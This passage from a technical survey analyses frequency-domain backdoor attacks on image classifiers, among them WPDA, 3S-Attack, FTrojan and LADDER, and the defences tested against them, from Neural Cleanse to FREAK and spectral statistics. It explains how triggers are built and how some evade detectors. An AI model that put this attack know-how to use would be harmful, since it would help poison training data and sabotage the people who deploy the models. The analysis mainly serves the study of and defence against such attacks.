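A simpler wavelet attack came from work on satellite and aerial images. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) presents WABA, which splits both the clean picture and a trigger picture into smooth and detailed parts. It blends only the smooth parts and then rebuilds the picture with its original detail:

$$L'=(1-a)L_{\text{clean}}+a\,L_{\text{trigger}},\qquad H'=H_{\text{clean}}.$$

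This is close to blending in a blurred copy of the trigger picture, so WABA should add little high-frequency content. The trigger picture can still be faintly visible if $a$ is large.

*FRIB* (2022) borrows a wavelet-based method for hiding watermarks in images. The watermark strengthens the trigger in poisoned images whose labels still match their content, so the attack needs fewer poisoned images.

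### WPDA

*WPDA* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) also aims to poison fewer images. The attacker supplies data but has no access to training. The attack uses wavelet packets, which split every part of the picture again at each level, whereas an ordinary wavelet transform splits only the smooth part. Two levels give 16 regions of the spectrum, and three give 64.

WPDA scores each region by averaging its coefficients over all training images and taking the absolute value. It arranges the regions in groups of four and selects the highest-scoring region in each, leaving out the lowest frequencies. This gives four regions for CIFAR-10 and 16 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

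Song and colleagues call the selected regions critical because they take a high score to indicate real information rather than noise. But the printed formula averages the coefficients before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative coefficients cancel, and a region full of strong edges could score close to zero. The score seems to measure a consistent bias across the dataset more than the amount of detail in a region.

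The trigger starts as the Hello Kitty picture from the Blend attack. WPDA transforms it and reduces the coefficients in each region to their average. In a poisoned training image, these averages replace the image's own coefficients in the selected regions. In a test image, WPDA adds them to the existing coefficients, which preserves the image's detail.

| Poisoned CIFAR-10 images | WPDA, clean accuracy | WPDA, ASR | WABA, ASR | Blend, ASR |
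|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (0.004%) | 94.03% | 98.12% | 5.87% | 4.81% |
| 25 (0.05%) | 93.58% | 99.80% | 68.09% | 26.07% |
| 50 (0.1%) | 93.84% | 99.76% | 86.16% | 56.11% |
| 500 (1%) | 93.86% | 100% | 99.19% | 94.88% |

These results are for PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. With two poisoned images, ASR was lower on VGG19, at 77.50%. On PreAct-ResNet18, it was 85.01% for CIFAR-100 with two poisoned images and 80.99% for Tiny-ImageNet with four.

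WPDA's ASRs are far higher than those of the other attacks at low poisoning rates, but the table doesn't compare triggers of equal size. Song and colleagues also used a stronger test trigger at the lowest rates than at the higher ones. So the results don't show that choosing the right regions caused the improvement.

### WPDA's trigger as a set of spikes

Song and colleagues measured WPDA's visual stealth with SSIM and mean squared error. They also counted poisoning few images as stealth, since people and detectors then have fewer chances to notice one. At the lowest poisoning rate, three detectors that examine the network's activations or predictions found none of the poisoned images. None of these tests examines the image's spectrum.

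WPDA's construction gives a good idea of what a spectral test would find. When WPDA converts a region filled with one constant back to pixels, the result is a regular pattern. For the four regions used on CIFAR-10, each pattern is a single wave, apart from effects near the border. One wave has eight cycles across the image. The other three alternate from each pixel to the next in at least one direction, which is the highest frequency an image can hold.

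The test trigger is therefore concentrated in about six of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients, most of them at frequencies where photographs have very little power. These coefficients should appear as isolated bright points in an average map of submitted images. Averaging the trigger's coefficients makes it less visible in pixels but produces a spectral spike that a frequency detector could find.

This may also explain why the attack needs so few examples. WPDA's waves closely resemble Yang and colleagues' one-pixel checkerboard, which also worked with few poisoned images.

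The poisoned training images would be harder to find by averaging, because two pictures in 50,000 barely affect an average. A defender would have to examine the pictures one at a time. This could reveal the poisoned ones, because each has lost its natural detail in four of the 16 regions.

### WaveAttack

*WaveAttack* (Xia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports a PSNR up to 28.27% higher than earlier attacks' and an SSIM up to 1.61% higher. Percentages are misleading for PSNR because decibels are logarithmic. A 28.27% increase from 30 decibels cuts the squared error by a factor of about 7, while the same percentage increase from 40 decibels cuts it by a factor of about 13. Both measures compare pixels, so neither is evidence that the trigger is hidden in the spectrum.

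### 3S-Attack

Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues designed *3S-Attack* to make poisoned images resemble clean ones in the network's internal features, as well as in pixels and spectrum. The attacker can alter training data but has no access to the victim's network or training process.

The attacker trains a separate network on clean data, picks a picture from the target class, and uses Grad-CAM to map the areas that most influenced the network's prediction. Multiplying the picture by this map suppresses the less important areas. The attacker then takes the DCT of the original and the masked picture and uses the coefficients that are nearly the same in both as the trigger, on the theory that they represent the features the network uses.

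The paper describes "nearly the same" in two ways. Its algorithm requires the absolute difference to be below a threshold. Most high-frequency coefficients in a photograph are close to zero, so many would pass this test whether or not they were related to the object. Elsewhere the paper describes a percentage similarity, which would largely avoid this problem.

To poison an image, the attacker moves its coefficients at the chosen frequencies part of the way towards the trigger's values:

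$$D'(u,v)=(1-\rho)D_x(u,v)+\rho\,D_{\text{trigger}}(u,v).$$

(The paper's algorithm again has the weights reversed compared with its description.)

### Limiting the pixel changes

In early experiments, converting these images back to pixels left visible artifacts. The trigger typically covers 1% to 5% of the frequency map, or about 10 to 50 coefficients in a 32 by 32 image. Suppose that an attack changes 50 of them by 20 each. The typical pixel change is then

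$$\frac{20\sqrt{50}}{32}\approx 4.4\text{ levels},$$

but in a spot where all the waves peak together it could reach

$$\frac{50\times 20}{16}\approx 63\text{ levels}.$$

Yin and colleagues therefore cap the change to each pixel at $\tau$:

$$\delta'(r,c)=\max\big(-\tau,\min(\tau,\delta(r,c))\big).$$

This removes the worst spots, but cutting off a peak in the pixels also changes many frequency coefficients at once, including those in the trigger. When Yin and colleagues selected too many frequencies on CIFAR-10, ASR fell. They suggest that the pixel changes exceeded the cap and that capping them reversed many of the intended changes to the spectrum. They say that in most cases the changes stay below the cap, so it has no effect.

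| Dataset | ASR | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.47% | 46.0 | 0.943 |
| German signs | 94.12% | 32.8 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.29% | 35.7 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.38% | 31.7 | 0.946 |
| Animal10 | 97.42% | 30.8 | 0.962 |

The paper doesn't tabulate clean accuracy, so it's hard to judge how much the attack harms ordinary performance. On CIFAR-10, WaNet and BppAttack had higher ASRs than 3S-Attack but lower PSNRs. The comparison with FIBA is less informative, because the paper's version of FIBA had a PSNR of only 15.5 decibels on CIFAR-10, about 14 decibels lower than both DUBA's designers and Liu and colleagues measured.

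The DCT detector flagged only 0.98% of 3S-Attack's Animal10 images and a similarly low share of its images of German traffic signs. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the trigger's small, irregular set of frequencies, which differs from those in the triggers the detector learned from.

The attack was less successful at its third aim. Grad-CAM maps looked similar for clean and poisoned images, but activation clustering, which groups each class's images by their activations inside the network, still identified the target class on both German signs and Animal10. The attacker had chosen the trigger using a different network and could not control which features the victim's network would use to recognise it.

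## Does the trained model reveal a frequency trigger?

Defences can find a frequency trigger by examining the trained network, but those that look for a small patch usually fail. Wang and colleagues tested five such defences on FTrojan, and none removed the backdoor or reliably detected it. FREAK, a detector that examines which frequencies the network relies on, caught every FTrojan image in its test and 90% of FIBA's. Several newer defences that assume nothing about the trigger's shape also work against low-frequency triggers.

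### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse examines a finished network by trying to reconstruct its trigger. It assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern. For each label, it looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ that make the network give that label to almost any clean picture $x$ altered as follows:

$$\tilde x=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and each mask value lies between 0 (leave the pixel alone) and 1 (replace it). The search prefers masks with a small total. If the network contains a patch backdoor, the target label should need a much smaller mask than the others. With $s_i$ as the mask total for label $i$, the anomaly index is

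$$\frac{|s_i-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\text{median}_j\,|s_j-\text{median}(s)|},$$

and an index above 2 for an unusually small mask counts as evidence of a backdoor.

Wang and colleagues measured an anomaly index of 1.62 for an FTrojan-backdoored network trained on German traffic signs and 1.85 for one trained on CIFAR-10, so Neural Cleanse classified both as clean. The corresponding networks without a backdoor scored 1.33 and 1.25, so the backdoor may have left a weak signal. A threshold of 1.5 would have separated these four networks, but four are too few to set a threshold.

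Wang and colleagues' explanation is that FTrojan's trigger covers the whole image. This seems incomplete, because the values of a faint mask can have a small total even when the mask covers the whole image. FTrojan typically changes a CIFAR-10 pixel by about 2.3 levels. A mask value of about $2.3/128\approx 0.018$ is enough to move a mid-grey pixel that far towards black or white. Over 1,024 pixels, this adds up to about 18, compared with 16 for a fully opaque 4 by 4 patch.

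Two other difficulties may matter more. Masking pulls each pixel towards a fixed value, so the size of the change depends on the picture, whereas FTrojan adds the same pattern every time. Faint patterns over the whole image can also make networks without a backdoor misclassify images, so the masks for the other labels might be about as small as the one for the target label.

LADDER's low-frequency trigger also kept the index below 2 on all five datasets that Liu and colleagues tested. ABS, a related method that looks for individual neurons able to force a label and builds a trigger from them, also failed to detect FTrojan. Its reconstructed triggers had a success rate of zero on both the clean and the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks.

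### STRIP

STRIP checks pictures as people submit them. It overlays each one with several clean pictures and looks at how much the network's predictions vary. An ordinary picture should produce varied predictions. A picture with a strong trigger should keep getting the target label, which gives a low entropy

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to label $i$. The method therefore assumes that the trigger still works after the overlay.

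The trained model mostly doesn't reveal FTrojan's trigger. STRIP rejected 2.0% of triggered German traffic signs, compared with 4.1% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 22.6% of triggered pictures and 10.95% of clean ones.

Wang and colleagues say that overlaying pictures changes the spectrum so much that the trigger stops working. If the overlay is a simple average, the effect on the trigger is easy to calculate:

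$$D\big(\tfrac12(x+\delta)+\tfrac12x'\big)=\tfrac12D(x)+\tfrac12D(x')+\tfrac12D(\delta).$$

FTrojan's change of 30 becomes 15. A white patch is still conspicuous at half strength, but a trigger that was already faint may become too weak for the network to respond to. The second picture also adds its own large coefficients at low frequencies. This fits LADDER's results, where the entropies of clean and triggered pictures almost completely overlapped on all three datasets shown.

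### Repairing the suspicious area

Februus uses Grad-CAM to find the area that contributed most to the prediction, cuts it out and fills the hole with a generative network. This relies on the trigger occupying a limited area, usually away from the centre of the image. FTrojan's trigger is not confined to such an area, and Grad-CAM maps of its triggered images look much like those of clean images, though the highlighted area is generally somewhat larger.

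| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | ASR, before | ASR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | 97.56% | 22.15% | 88.62% | 72.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.42% | 10.60% | 99.55% | 76.73% |

An accuracy of 10.6% on CIFAR-10 is about what guessing would give. The clean test images contain no trigger, so a hidden trigger can't have caused the damage. Wang and colleagues ran Februus with its default settings, which may not have suited these networks. It was useless here, but a better-tuned version might at least preserve clean accuracy.

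Liu and colleagues found the same difficulty with LADDER. Grad-CAM highlighted almost the same areas in clean and poisoned images on all five datasets.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

Fine-pruning removes neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with those that respond least to clean images. It relies on the backdoor using neurons that are inactive on clean images. A trigger made from the same low frequencies as ordinary image content might not need separate neurons.

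When Liu and colleagues pruned networks containing LADDER's backdoor, clean accuracy fell faster than ASR. They report that the attack still worked at the end, when clean accuracy was almost zero. This final result is weak evidence about the backdoor, because a network that has lost nearly all the neurons in its last convolutional layer gives nearly every picture the same label. If that happens to be the target label, ASR will be close to 100%. The earlier part of the process is better evidence, because clean accuracy was already falling while the attack still worked.

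Fine-tuning the whole network can also fail. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) first trains a "teacher" network on a little clean data, then fine-tunes the suspect network to match the teacher's internal attention. It lowered FTrojan's ASR only from 98.46% to 98.15% on German signs and from 99.80% to 99.41% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a faint trigger barely changes the network's weights, so distillation has little to correct, but they didn't measure the weights.

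There is only weak evidence that a smooth trigger is easier to remove. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) includes an attack labelled LF, which appears to be Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, ordinary fine-tuning reduced its ASR from 13.83% to 1.31%, and fine-pruning reduced it to 1.29%. The starting ASR was far below the 97.25% that Zeng and colleagues reported on their own network, so the model had barely learned the backdoor before any defence was applied.

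### Newer defences

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues test six more recent defences on CIFAR-10. ASD, CBD and DBD change how the network is trained, so the defender must control training. FIP, MM-BD and MOTH start from a trained network. The table gives the ASR that remained after each defence.

| Defence | Approach | BadNets | SIG | DUBA | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASD | Sorts training images into clean and poisoned groups | 1.2% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 25.0% |
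| CBD | Trains one network to capture false associations and another to avoid them | 1.1% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| DBD | Learns features without labels, then filters the labelled images | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| FIP | Purifies the network using Fisher information, a measure of sensitivity to its weights | 1.9% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| MM-BD | Looks for abnormal margins between the network's outputs | 3.1% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 94.9% |
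| MOTH | Adds training that pushes the classes further apart | 0.7% | 65.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Without a defence, ASR was at least 97% in every case except SIG in the MOTH test, where it was 82.7%. Five of the six defences greatly weakened LADDER. Clean accuracy fell moderately, by 3.2 percentage points with each of DBD, FIP, MM-BD and MOTH and by 1.4 with ASD, and it rose slightly with CBD.

According to the appendix, MM-BD and MOTH detect LADDER, but the attack success rates it cites, 10.4% and 0.8%, are for FIP and MOTH. Against MM-BD, LADDER still succeeded 94.9% of the time. MM-BD also failed against SIG and DUBA, but it cut the success rate of Blend to 10.8% and of WaNet to 8.7%. All five triggers cover the whole image, so coverage can't explain why MM-BD missed some and not others.

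DBD's success makes sense, because a network can't learn to connect a trigger of any frequency with a label while it trains without labels. ASD was less effective against LADDER than against the other attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the trigger's small size, which makes poisoned images more likely to be put in the clean group.

These results help a defender who trains on data from an untrusted supplier. A user who receives a finished network from an outside trainer can't use ASD, CBD or DBD, because training is already over. Liu and colleagues tested only attacks in which the attacker did not control training, and they suggest that an attacker who does could also train the network to give clean and poisoned images similar internal features.

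A faint trigger can leave clear traces inside a network. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks by their effects on images, internal features and weights. WaNet and BppAttack changed the images very little, but their traces were mixed in the features and mixed to high in the weights. None of the ten attacks writes its trigger into chosen frequency coefficients, so the results apply only indirectly to FTrojan and LADDER. Still, they are a reason to measure FTrojan's effect on the weights before concluding that it has none.

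### Reconstructing triggers that aren't patches

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, extended the method behind Neural Cleanse to other kinds of trigger. (This is Zhenting Wang's group, not Tong Wang's, which designed FTrojan.) Their definition applies the mask after an invertible transform $\phi$:

$$\tilde x=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big).$$

If $\phi$ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. If $\phi$ is the Fourier transform, a mask of 1 at the chosen coefficients and 0 elsewhere gives Hammoud and Ghanem's attack exactly, with $t$ holding the replacement values. A trigger spread over every pixel can therefore have a very small mask in the right space.

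The defender doesn't know which space the attacker used, so UNICORN learns the transform. One neural network stands in for $\phi$ and another for its inverse, and the search optimises both together with the mask and the pattern. It needs only ten clean pictures per class, and it imposes four constraints:

- Transforming a picture and back must nearly restore it.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the transformed space.
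- The altered picture must stay similar to the original, with an SSIM above 0.85.
- The trigger must control the prediction through a small part of the network's internal activations, whatever the rest of the picture contains.

The table shows how often the reconstructed triggers produced the target label on new pictures, for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
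| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% |
| Blend | 90.75% | 99.74% |
| SIG | 89.69% | 99.17% |
| Photo filters (average of three) | 68.34% | 96.20% |
| WaNet | 61.90% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | 55.83% | 99.33% |

Neural Cleanse did nearly as well on Blend and SIG as on the patch. Both triggers cover the whole picture, so spreading a trigger out doesn't by itself prevent the search from finding a pattern that works. These percentages aren't detection rates, though, because to detect a backdoor Neural Cleanse also has to find that the mask for the target label is unusually small.

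*UNICORN* doesn't test a trigger written into DCT or Fourier coefficients. The closest trigger it tests is SIG's, a fixed wave that resembles FTrojan's, so UNICORN could plausibly reconstruct FTrojan's trigger too, though it is much fainter. FIBA would be a harder test because its change depends on each picture's spectrum, and the learned transform would have to represent that dependence.

A flexible search might also find a pattern that fools a network with no backdoor. The fourth constraint is meant to prevent this by requiring the kind of internal behaviour that a backdoor produces. Removing it lowered the average success of the reconstructed triggers on another network from 94.25% to 64.56%. Dropping a constraint should make it easier to fit the pictures used in the search, so the success rate probably fell because the triggers worked less well on new pictures.

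### The TrojAI programme

The largest organised test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2020, it gave research teams collections of clean and backdoored models to tell apart. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Statistical analysis of the weights is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare them with. Trigger reconstruction takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

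The report summarises a published low-frequency attack that alters an image's Fourier spectrum. It describes the trigger as almost invisible, effective even when the attacker has no access to the model, and hidden in both pixels and frequencies, which makes the attack particularly hard to detect by filtering images or visualising the trigger. The point about filtering fits the blurring tests on LFBA and LADDER. But the passage comes from a literature review, not the programme's own tests, so it provides no new evidence about how well TrojAI's detectors handle low-frequency triggers.

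Two of the programme's general findings also apply here. Models can develop "natural" trojans (exploitable shortcuts) without any attacker, so a reconstructed trigger doesn't prove sabotage. Reese and colleagues also consider complete removal of a backdoor unsolved, because weaknesses may remain after a repair.

### How FREAK works

*Don't FREAK Out* is based on the idea that a backdoored network must rely on the trigger's frequencies when it classifies a triggered image. The detector, FREAK, needs the network and a few clean images, but no example of the trigger. It works in six steps.

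**1. Measure sensitivity.** FREAK finds the class with the highest score for an image, then calculates how that score (the top "logit") would change with a small increase in each Fourier amplitude:

$$s(u,v)=\frac{\partial f_{\text{top}}(x)}{\partial A(u,v)}.$$

This is the gradient with respect to the amplitudes, with the phases held fixed. To see what it measures, let $G$ be the Fourier transform of the ordinary pixel gradient, with phase $\varphi_G$. The chain rule gives

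$$s(u,v)=\frac{1}{HW}\,|G(u,v)|\cos\big(\varphi(u,v)-\varphi_G(u,v)\big).$$

The sensitivity is high at frequencies where the network responds strongly and the image's own frequency component is in phase with that response. The trigger should produce both conditions at the frequencies it uses.

**2. Keep the most sensitive positions.** FREAK sets the $k$ highest values to 1 and the rest to 0. The experiments use $k=5{,}000$, about a tenth of the positions in a 224 by 224 map.

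**3. Build a reference.** It averages these maps over 32 clean images.

**4. Measure distances.** For another 128 clean images, FREAK counts the marked positions in each small area of the map and calculates the Wasserstein distance to the reference, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work is the amount moved times the distance moved, so moving 100 marks by three areas takes 300 units.

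**5. Model the clean distances.** FREAK fits a normal distribution to them. For a single distance $d$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-likelihood is

$$LL(d)=-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{(d-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

It then records the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of these log-likelihoods over the 128 images.

**6. Test a new image.** FREAK flags an image if its log-likelihood is more than $\alpha\sigma_c$ above or below $\mu_c$. The experiments use $\alpha = 1$.

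If clean distances followed a normal distribution, this threshold would flag at least 12% of clean images, but the measured rates are between 1.4% and 5.3%. A few extreme clean images may have widened the threshold, or the code may differ from the description. A defender should therefore choose $\alpha$ by testing it on clean images rather than relying on the formula.

### What FREAK detects

The tests used ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, with 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean test images for each attack. (The paper gives the poisoning rate as 5% in one place and 10% in another.)

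| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 100.00% | 1.39% |
| Check Your Other Door | 99.25% | 1.56% |
| BadNets | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| FIBA | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| SIG | 84.51% | 4.74% |
| Blend | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| WaNet | 2.34% | 1.95% |

FREAK's results on the three frequency attacks are very good, particularly since it had no example triggers to work from. On WaNet, it flagged triggered and clean images at almost the same rate, so it essentially could not tell them apart. Zeng and colleagues' detector, which uses only the image, also misses WaNet but catches most Blend images. A defender could cover more attacks by using both detectors, but would still miss warping attacks such as WaNet.

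FREAK detects Hammoud and Ghanem's attack even though the attack uses frequencies to which a clean network is already sensitive. Their Fourier heatmap counts errors over many images, while FREAK calculates which frequencies support the prediction for a single image, so the two measures evidently pick out different frequencies.

### Low frequencies are harder for FREAK

FIBA was the hardest of the three frequency attacks to detect, even though its trigger was by far the largest. Its PSNR was 24.0 decibels, compared with 44.9 for FTrojan, so its squared pixel change was about 120 times as large. *Don't FREAK Out* explains that a clean network already relies on low frequencies, so a low-frequency trigger changes the sensitivity map less.

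The choice of Wasserstein distance adds to the problem because it depends on how far the marked positions move. The distance is large if a trigger shifts the network's reliance from low frequencies to high ones, but small if the shift is only from one low frequency to another.

The FREAK paper doesn't test an optimised low-frequency trigger. LFBA and LADDER came later, but Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger already existed. FIBA is an easier test than these attacks because it alters a whole square of amplitudes, whereas LADDER changes three coefficients in each colour channel and has a PSNR of 44.8 decibels on CIFAR-10. FREAK's 90% may therefore not hold for optimised low-frequency triggers.

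FREAK may also discard useful evidence. A network that depends on three coefficients might be extremely sensitive to them, but the second step records them as three marks among 5,000, and the fourth merges them with their neighbours. A detector that kept the size of the gradient at each position might do better on such triggers.

### Why networks learn faint triggers

A change of two levels in each pixel is hard to see, but a network can add up evidence from the whole picture. Suppose that part of the network computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that match the trigger $\delta$. Adding the trigger changes this sum by

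$$\frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\cdot\delta=\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

which is the trigger's total size. The change to any single pixel doesn't matter.

For one of FTrojan's coefficients, the total is 30 in each colour channel it alters. That is almost four times the standard deviation of fine detail in CIFAR-10, which the low-pass attack's PSNR implied was nearly 8. Natural variation is probably even smaller in the colour channels and at the very high frequency $(31,31)$, so the trigger is a strong signal to a network that has learned the right weights, even though people overlook it.

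The network learns the trigger during training because the trigger and label are the same in every poisoned image, while the objects vary. Each poisoned image therefore pushes the weights in a similar direction. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that poisoning 0.1% of the images was enough for a high attack success rate.

This holds for more than one kind of network. Liu and colleagues optimised triggers on four architectures, including a vision transformer, and tested each trigger on all four. The lowest ASR among the 16 combinations was 99.07%.

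A trigger can be too faint to work reliably. Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to balance a trigger's success against its size in the frequency domain. Most settings produced triggers with a total size below 0.01, for pixel values from 0 to 1, and these succeeded only 13% to 17% of the time.

### Two meanings of "frequency"

Neural networks tend to learn low frequencies first, which is called spectral bias. This refers to the frequency of the function that the network learns, not the frequency of a pattern in an image, so it does not imply that networks learn low-frequency triggers faster than high-frequency ones.

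Image frequency describes how fast brightness changes as you move across a picture. Function frequency describes how fast the network's output changes as you replace one picture with a slightly different one. For example, let $b$ be a picture's average brightness and $h$ its highest-frequency DCT coefficient, and consider two functions:

$$f_1(x)=\sin(100\,b),\qquad f_2(x)=\sin(0.01\,h).$$

The first function depends only on the lowest image frequency, but its output swings rapidly as brightness changes, so its function frequency is high. The second depends only on the finest detail in the image, but its output changes slowly, so its function frequency is low.

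A backdoor requires the target label's score to go from low to high when the trigger appears. This happens over a distance of $\lVert\delta\rVert$ in the space of possible pictures. If the rise is about half a wave, the function needs a frequency of roughly

$$\frac{1}{2\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

Image frequency doesn't appear in this expression, so spectral bias alone gives no reason to expect networks to learn smooth triggers more easily than fine-grained ones. It does give a reason to expect them to learn large triggers more easily than small ones.

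Liu and colleagues ran their noise test in different parts of the spectrum and also varied the trigger's total size. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10.

| Total size of trigger | Low frequencies | Middle frequencies | High frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.12% | 99.96% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 95.89% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 99.04% | 100% | 100% |

Larger triggers worked better at low frequencies, as the argument about function frequency would suggest. At every size, though, the low-frequency trigger had the lowest ASR, probably because natural variation is greater at low frequencies. Someone who confused the two meanings of frequency would expect the opposite. The experiment measured ASR only after training, so it doesn't directly test how quickly the network learned each trigger.

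Research on function frequency suggests that backdoors are easy to learn. *ProtegoFed* (2026), which studies language models trained on data from several parties, cites a finding that the mapping from trigger to target has lower frequency than the ordinary task and that models learn it faster. Text has no image frequencies, so "frequency" here must describe the function being learned. Intuitively, "give this answer whenever the trigger appears" is a simpler rule than the many distinctions that the ordinary task requires.

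*ProtegoFed* also describes MuScleLoRA, a defence based on this finding. It constrains training so that the model gives more priority to the higher-frequency mappings of the ordinary task. In principle, it could work against both FTrojan and LADDER, because it doesn't depend on where the trigger lies in the image's spectrum.

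## Are low-frequency triggers really undetectable in the spectrum?

Low-frequency triggers can be detected in the spectrum, although they are much harder to find in a single image than a sticker or a high-frequency pattern. Zeng and colleagues cut the attack success rate of their own smooth trigger from 97.25% to 19.72% by retraining their detector on that trigger. Liu and colleagues, who designed LADDER, found that even their trigger slightly changes the overall shape of an image's spectrum. The claim that such triggers are undetectable relies mostly on pictures of spectra, in which it can be hard to see changes that a simple statistic would pick up.

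### The case for invisibility

Qiao and colleagues averaged the DCT maps of 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from CelebA, with and without various triggers. FTrojan left two spikes, one in the middle of the map and one at the bottom right, and FIBA visibly shifted the map's colours. LFBA's map looked as smooth as the clean one, and they conclude that frequency inspection is ineffective against LFBA.

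Liu and colleagues got the same result for LADDER on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They also subtracted the spectra of clean and poisoned versions of the same picture. The difference maps for other attacks had bright pixels, while LADDER's was almost black. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a difference exists but say it isn't visible.

This is real evidence of stealth, because every picture in the triggered averages carried the trigger, whereas only about 5% would in a poisoned training set. If a trigger doesn't show up in those averages, nobody is likely to spot it in an average map of the whole dataset.

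### Why LADDER's difference map is dark

A defender can't draw a difference map, because it requires the clean original. How dark the map looks also depends on its brightness scale. On CIFAR-10, LADDER's trigger has a total size of 0.318, for pixel values from 0 to 1, spread over nine coefficients (three in each colour channel). The typical change to a coefficient is therefore

$$\frac{0.318}{\sqrt 9}\approx 0.106.$$

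On a map where 0 is black and 1 is white, LADDER's spots would be very dark grey. FTrojan's trigger has a total size of 0.485, but converting it to red, green and blue spreads this over six coefficients, so each typically changes by about 0.198. FTrojan's spots would be only about twice as bright as LADDER's. Multiplying LADDER's map by five, as Qiao and colleagues do with their own difference maps, would turn the dark grey into a mid-grey.

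### What average maps leave out

An average map normally shows the size of each coefficient and ignores its sign, so it is a poor way to find a trigger that always shifts a coefficient in the same direction.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a coefficient varies around zero in clean pictures, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the trigger adds 0.3 to it. The average squared coefficient rises from

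$$1.5^2=2.25\quad\text{to}\quad 1.5^2+0.3^2=2.34,$$

an increase of 4%. On a logarithmic colour scale that covers a factor of 1,000 in power, this is about half a percent of the range, which nobody would notice.

The ordinary average, which keeps the signs, moves from 0 to 0.3. Over 10,000 pictures its standard error is $1.5/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.015$, so the shift is 20 standard errors. Pictures whose map looks clean can therefore still contain very strong evidence of a trigger.

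### One picture and a whole class

The same invented trigger is very hard to find in one picture. The best simple rule is to flag any picture whose coefficient is above 0.15, halfway between the clean and triggered averages. If the natural values follow a bell curve, the rule classifies a balanced set of clean and triggered pictures with an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3}{2\times 1.5}\right)=\Phi(0.1)\approx 54\%,$$

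where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. Guessing would get 50%.

Now suppose that an attacker poisons 5% of a dataset like CIFAR-10, so that a third of the target class's 7,500 pictures carry the trigger. The class average moves by 0.1, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{7500}}\approx 0.0173.$$

The shift is nearly six standard errors. A defender who didn't know where to look would have to check 3,072 coefficients (1,024 in each colour channel) for each of ten classes, which makes 30,720 averages. The probability that any of them would shift this far by chance is about 1 in 4,000.

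This assumes that the defender knows the clean average exactly. Left-right symmetry gives an approximate value of zero for some coefficients, as it did for FTrojan's. Others have no such natural reference. A coefficient that compares the top of the picture with the bottom may have quite different averages for ships and frogs, so the defender needs trusted clean pictures of each class. With 1,000 of them, the standard error of the comparison is

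$$1.5\sqrt{\frac1{7500}+\frac1{1000}}\approx 0.051,$$

and the shift is only two standard errors. Among 30,720 averages, more than a thousand would differ by that much through chance alone.

Relabelled pictures can also shift a class average without any trigger, because they show different objects. A defender who finds a shift has good reason to inspect the class, but can't assume that a trigger caused it.

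An attacker can weaken the test by poisoning fewer pictures. Even if the defender knew the clean average exactly, the invented trigger would need about 2,000 poisoned pictures, or 4% of the dataset, to stand out reliably among so many averages. LFBA still had an ASR above 86% on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the invented trigger would move the class average by only 0.7 standard errors.

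Varying the trigger would weaken the test too. If half of the poisoned pictures had 0.3 added and the other half had 0.3 subtracted, the average wouldn't change. The variance would rise by just over 1%, which is also less than one standard error. But the network would have to learn two opposite patterns, which might require a larger trigger or more poisoned pictures.

### How realistic is the example?

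The important number is the ratio of the trigger's shift to the coefficient's natural spread, which is 0.2 in the example. We can roughly estimate it for LADDER, whose typical change of 0.106 is about 27 on the 0 to 255 scale. The low-pass attack's PSNR implied a standard deviation of nearly 8 for fine detail in CIFAR-10. We can extend that figure to lower frequencies using a power law with an exponent between 2 and 2.70.

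| DCT position | Estimated natural spread | Shift divided by spread | Accuracy on one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 81–186 | 0.15–0.33 | 53–57% |
| (5, 5) | 33–54 | 0.5–0.8 | 60–66% |
| (13, 13) | 13–15 | 1.8–2.2 | 82–86% |

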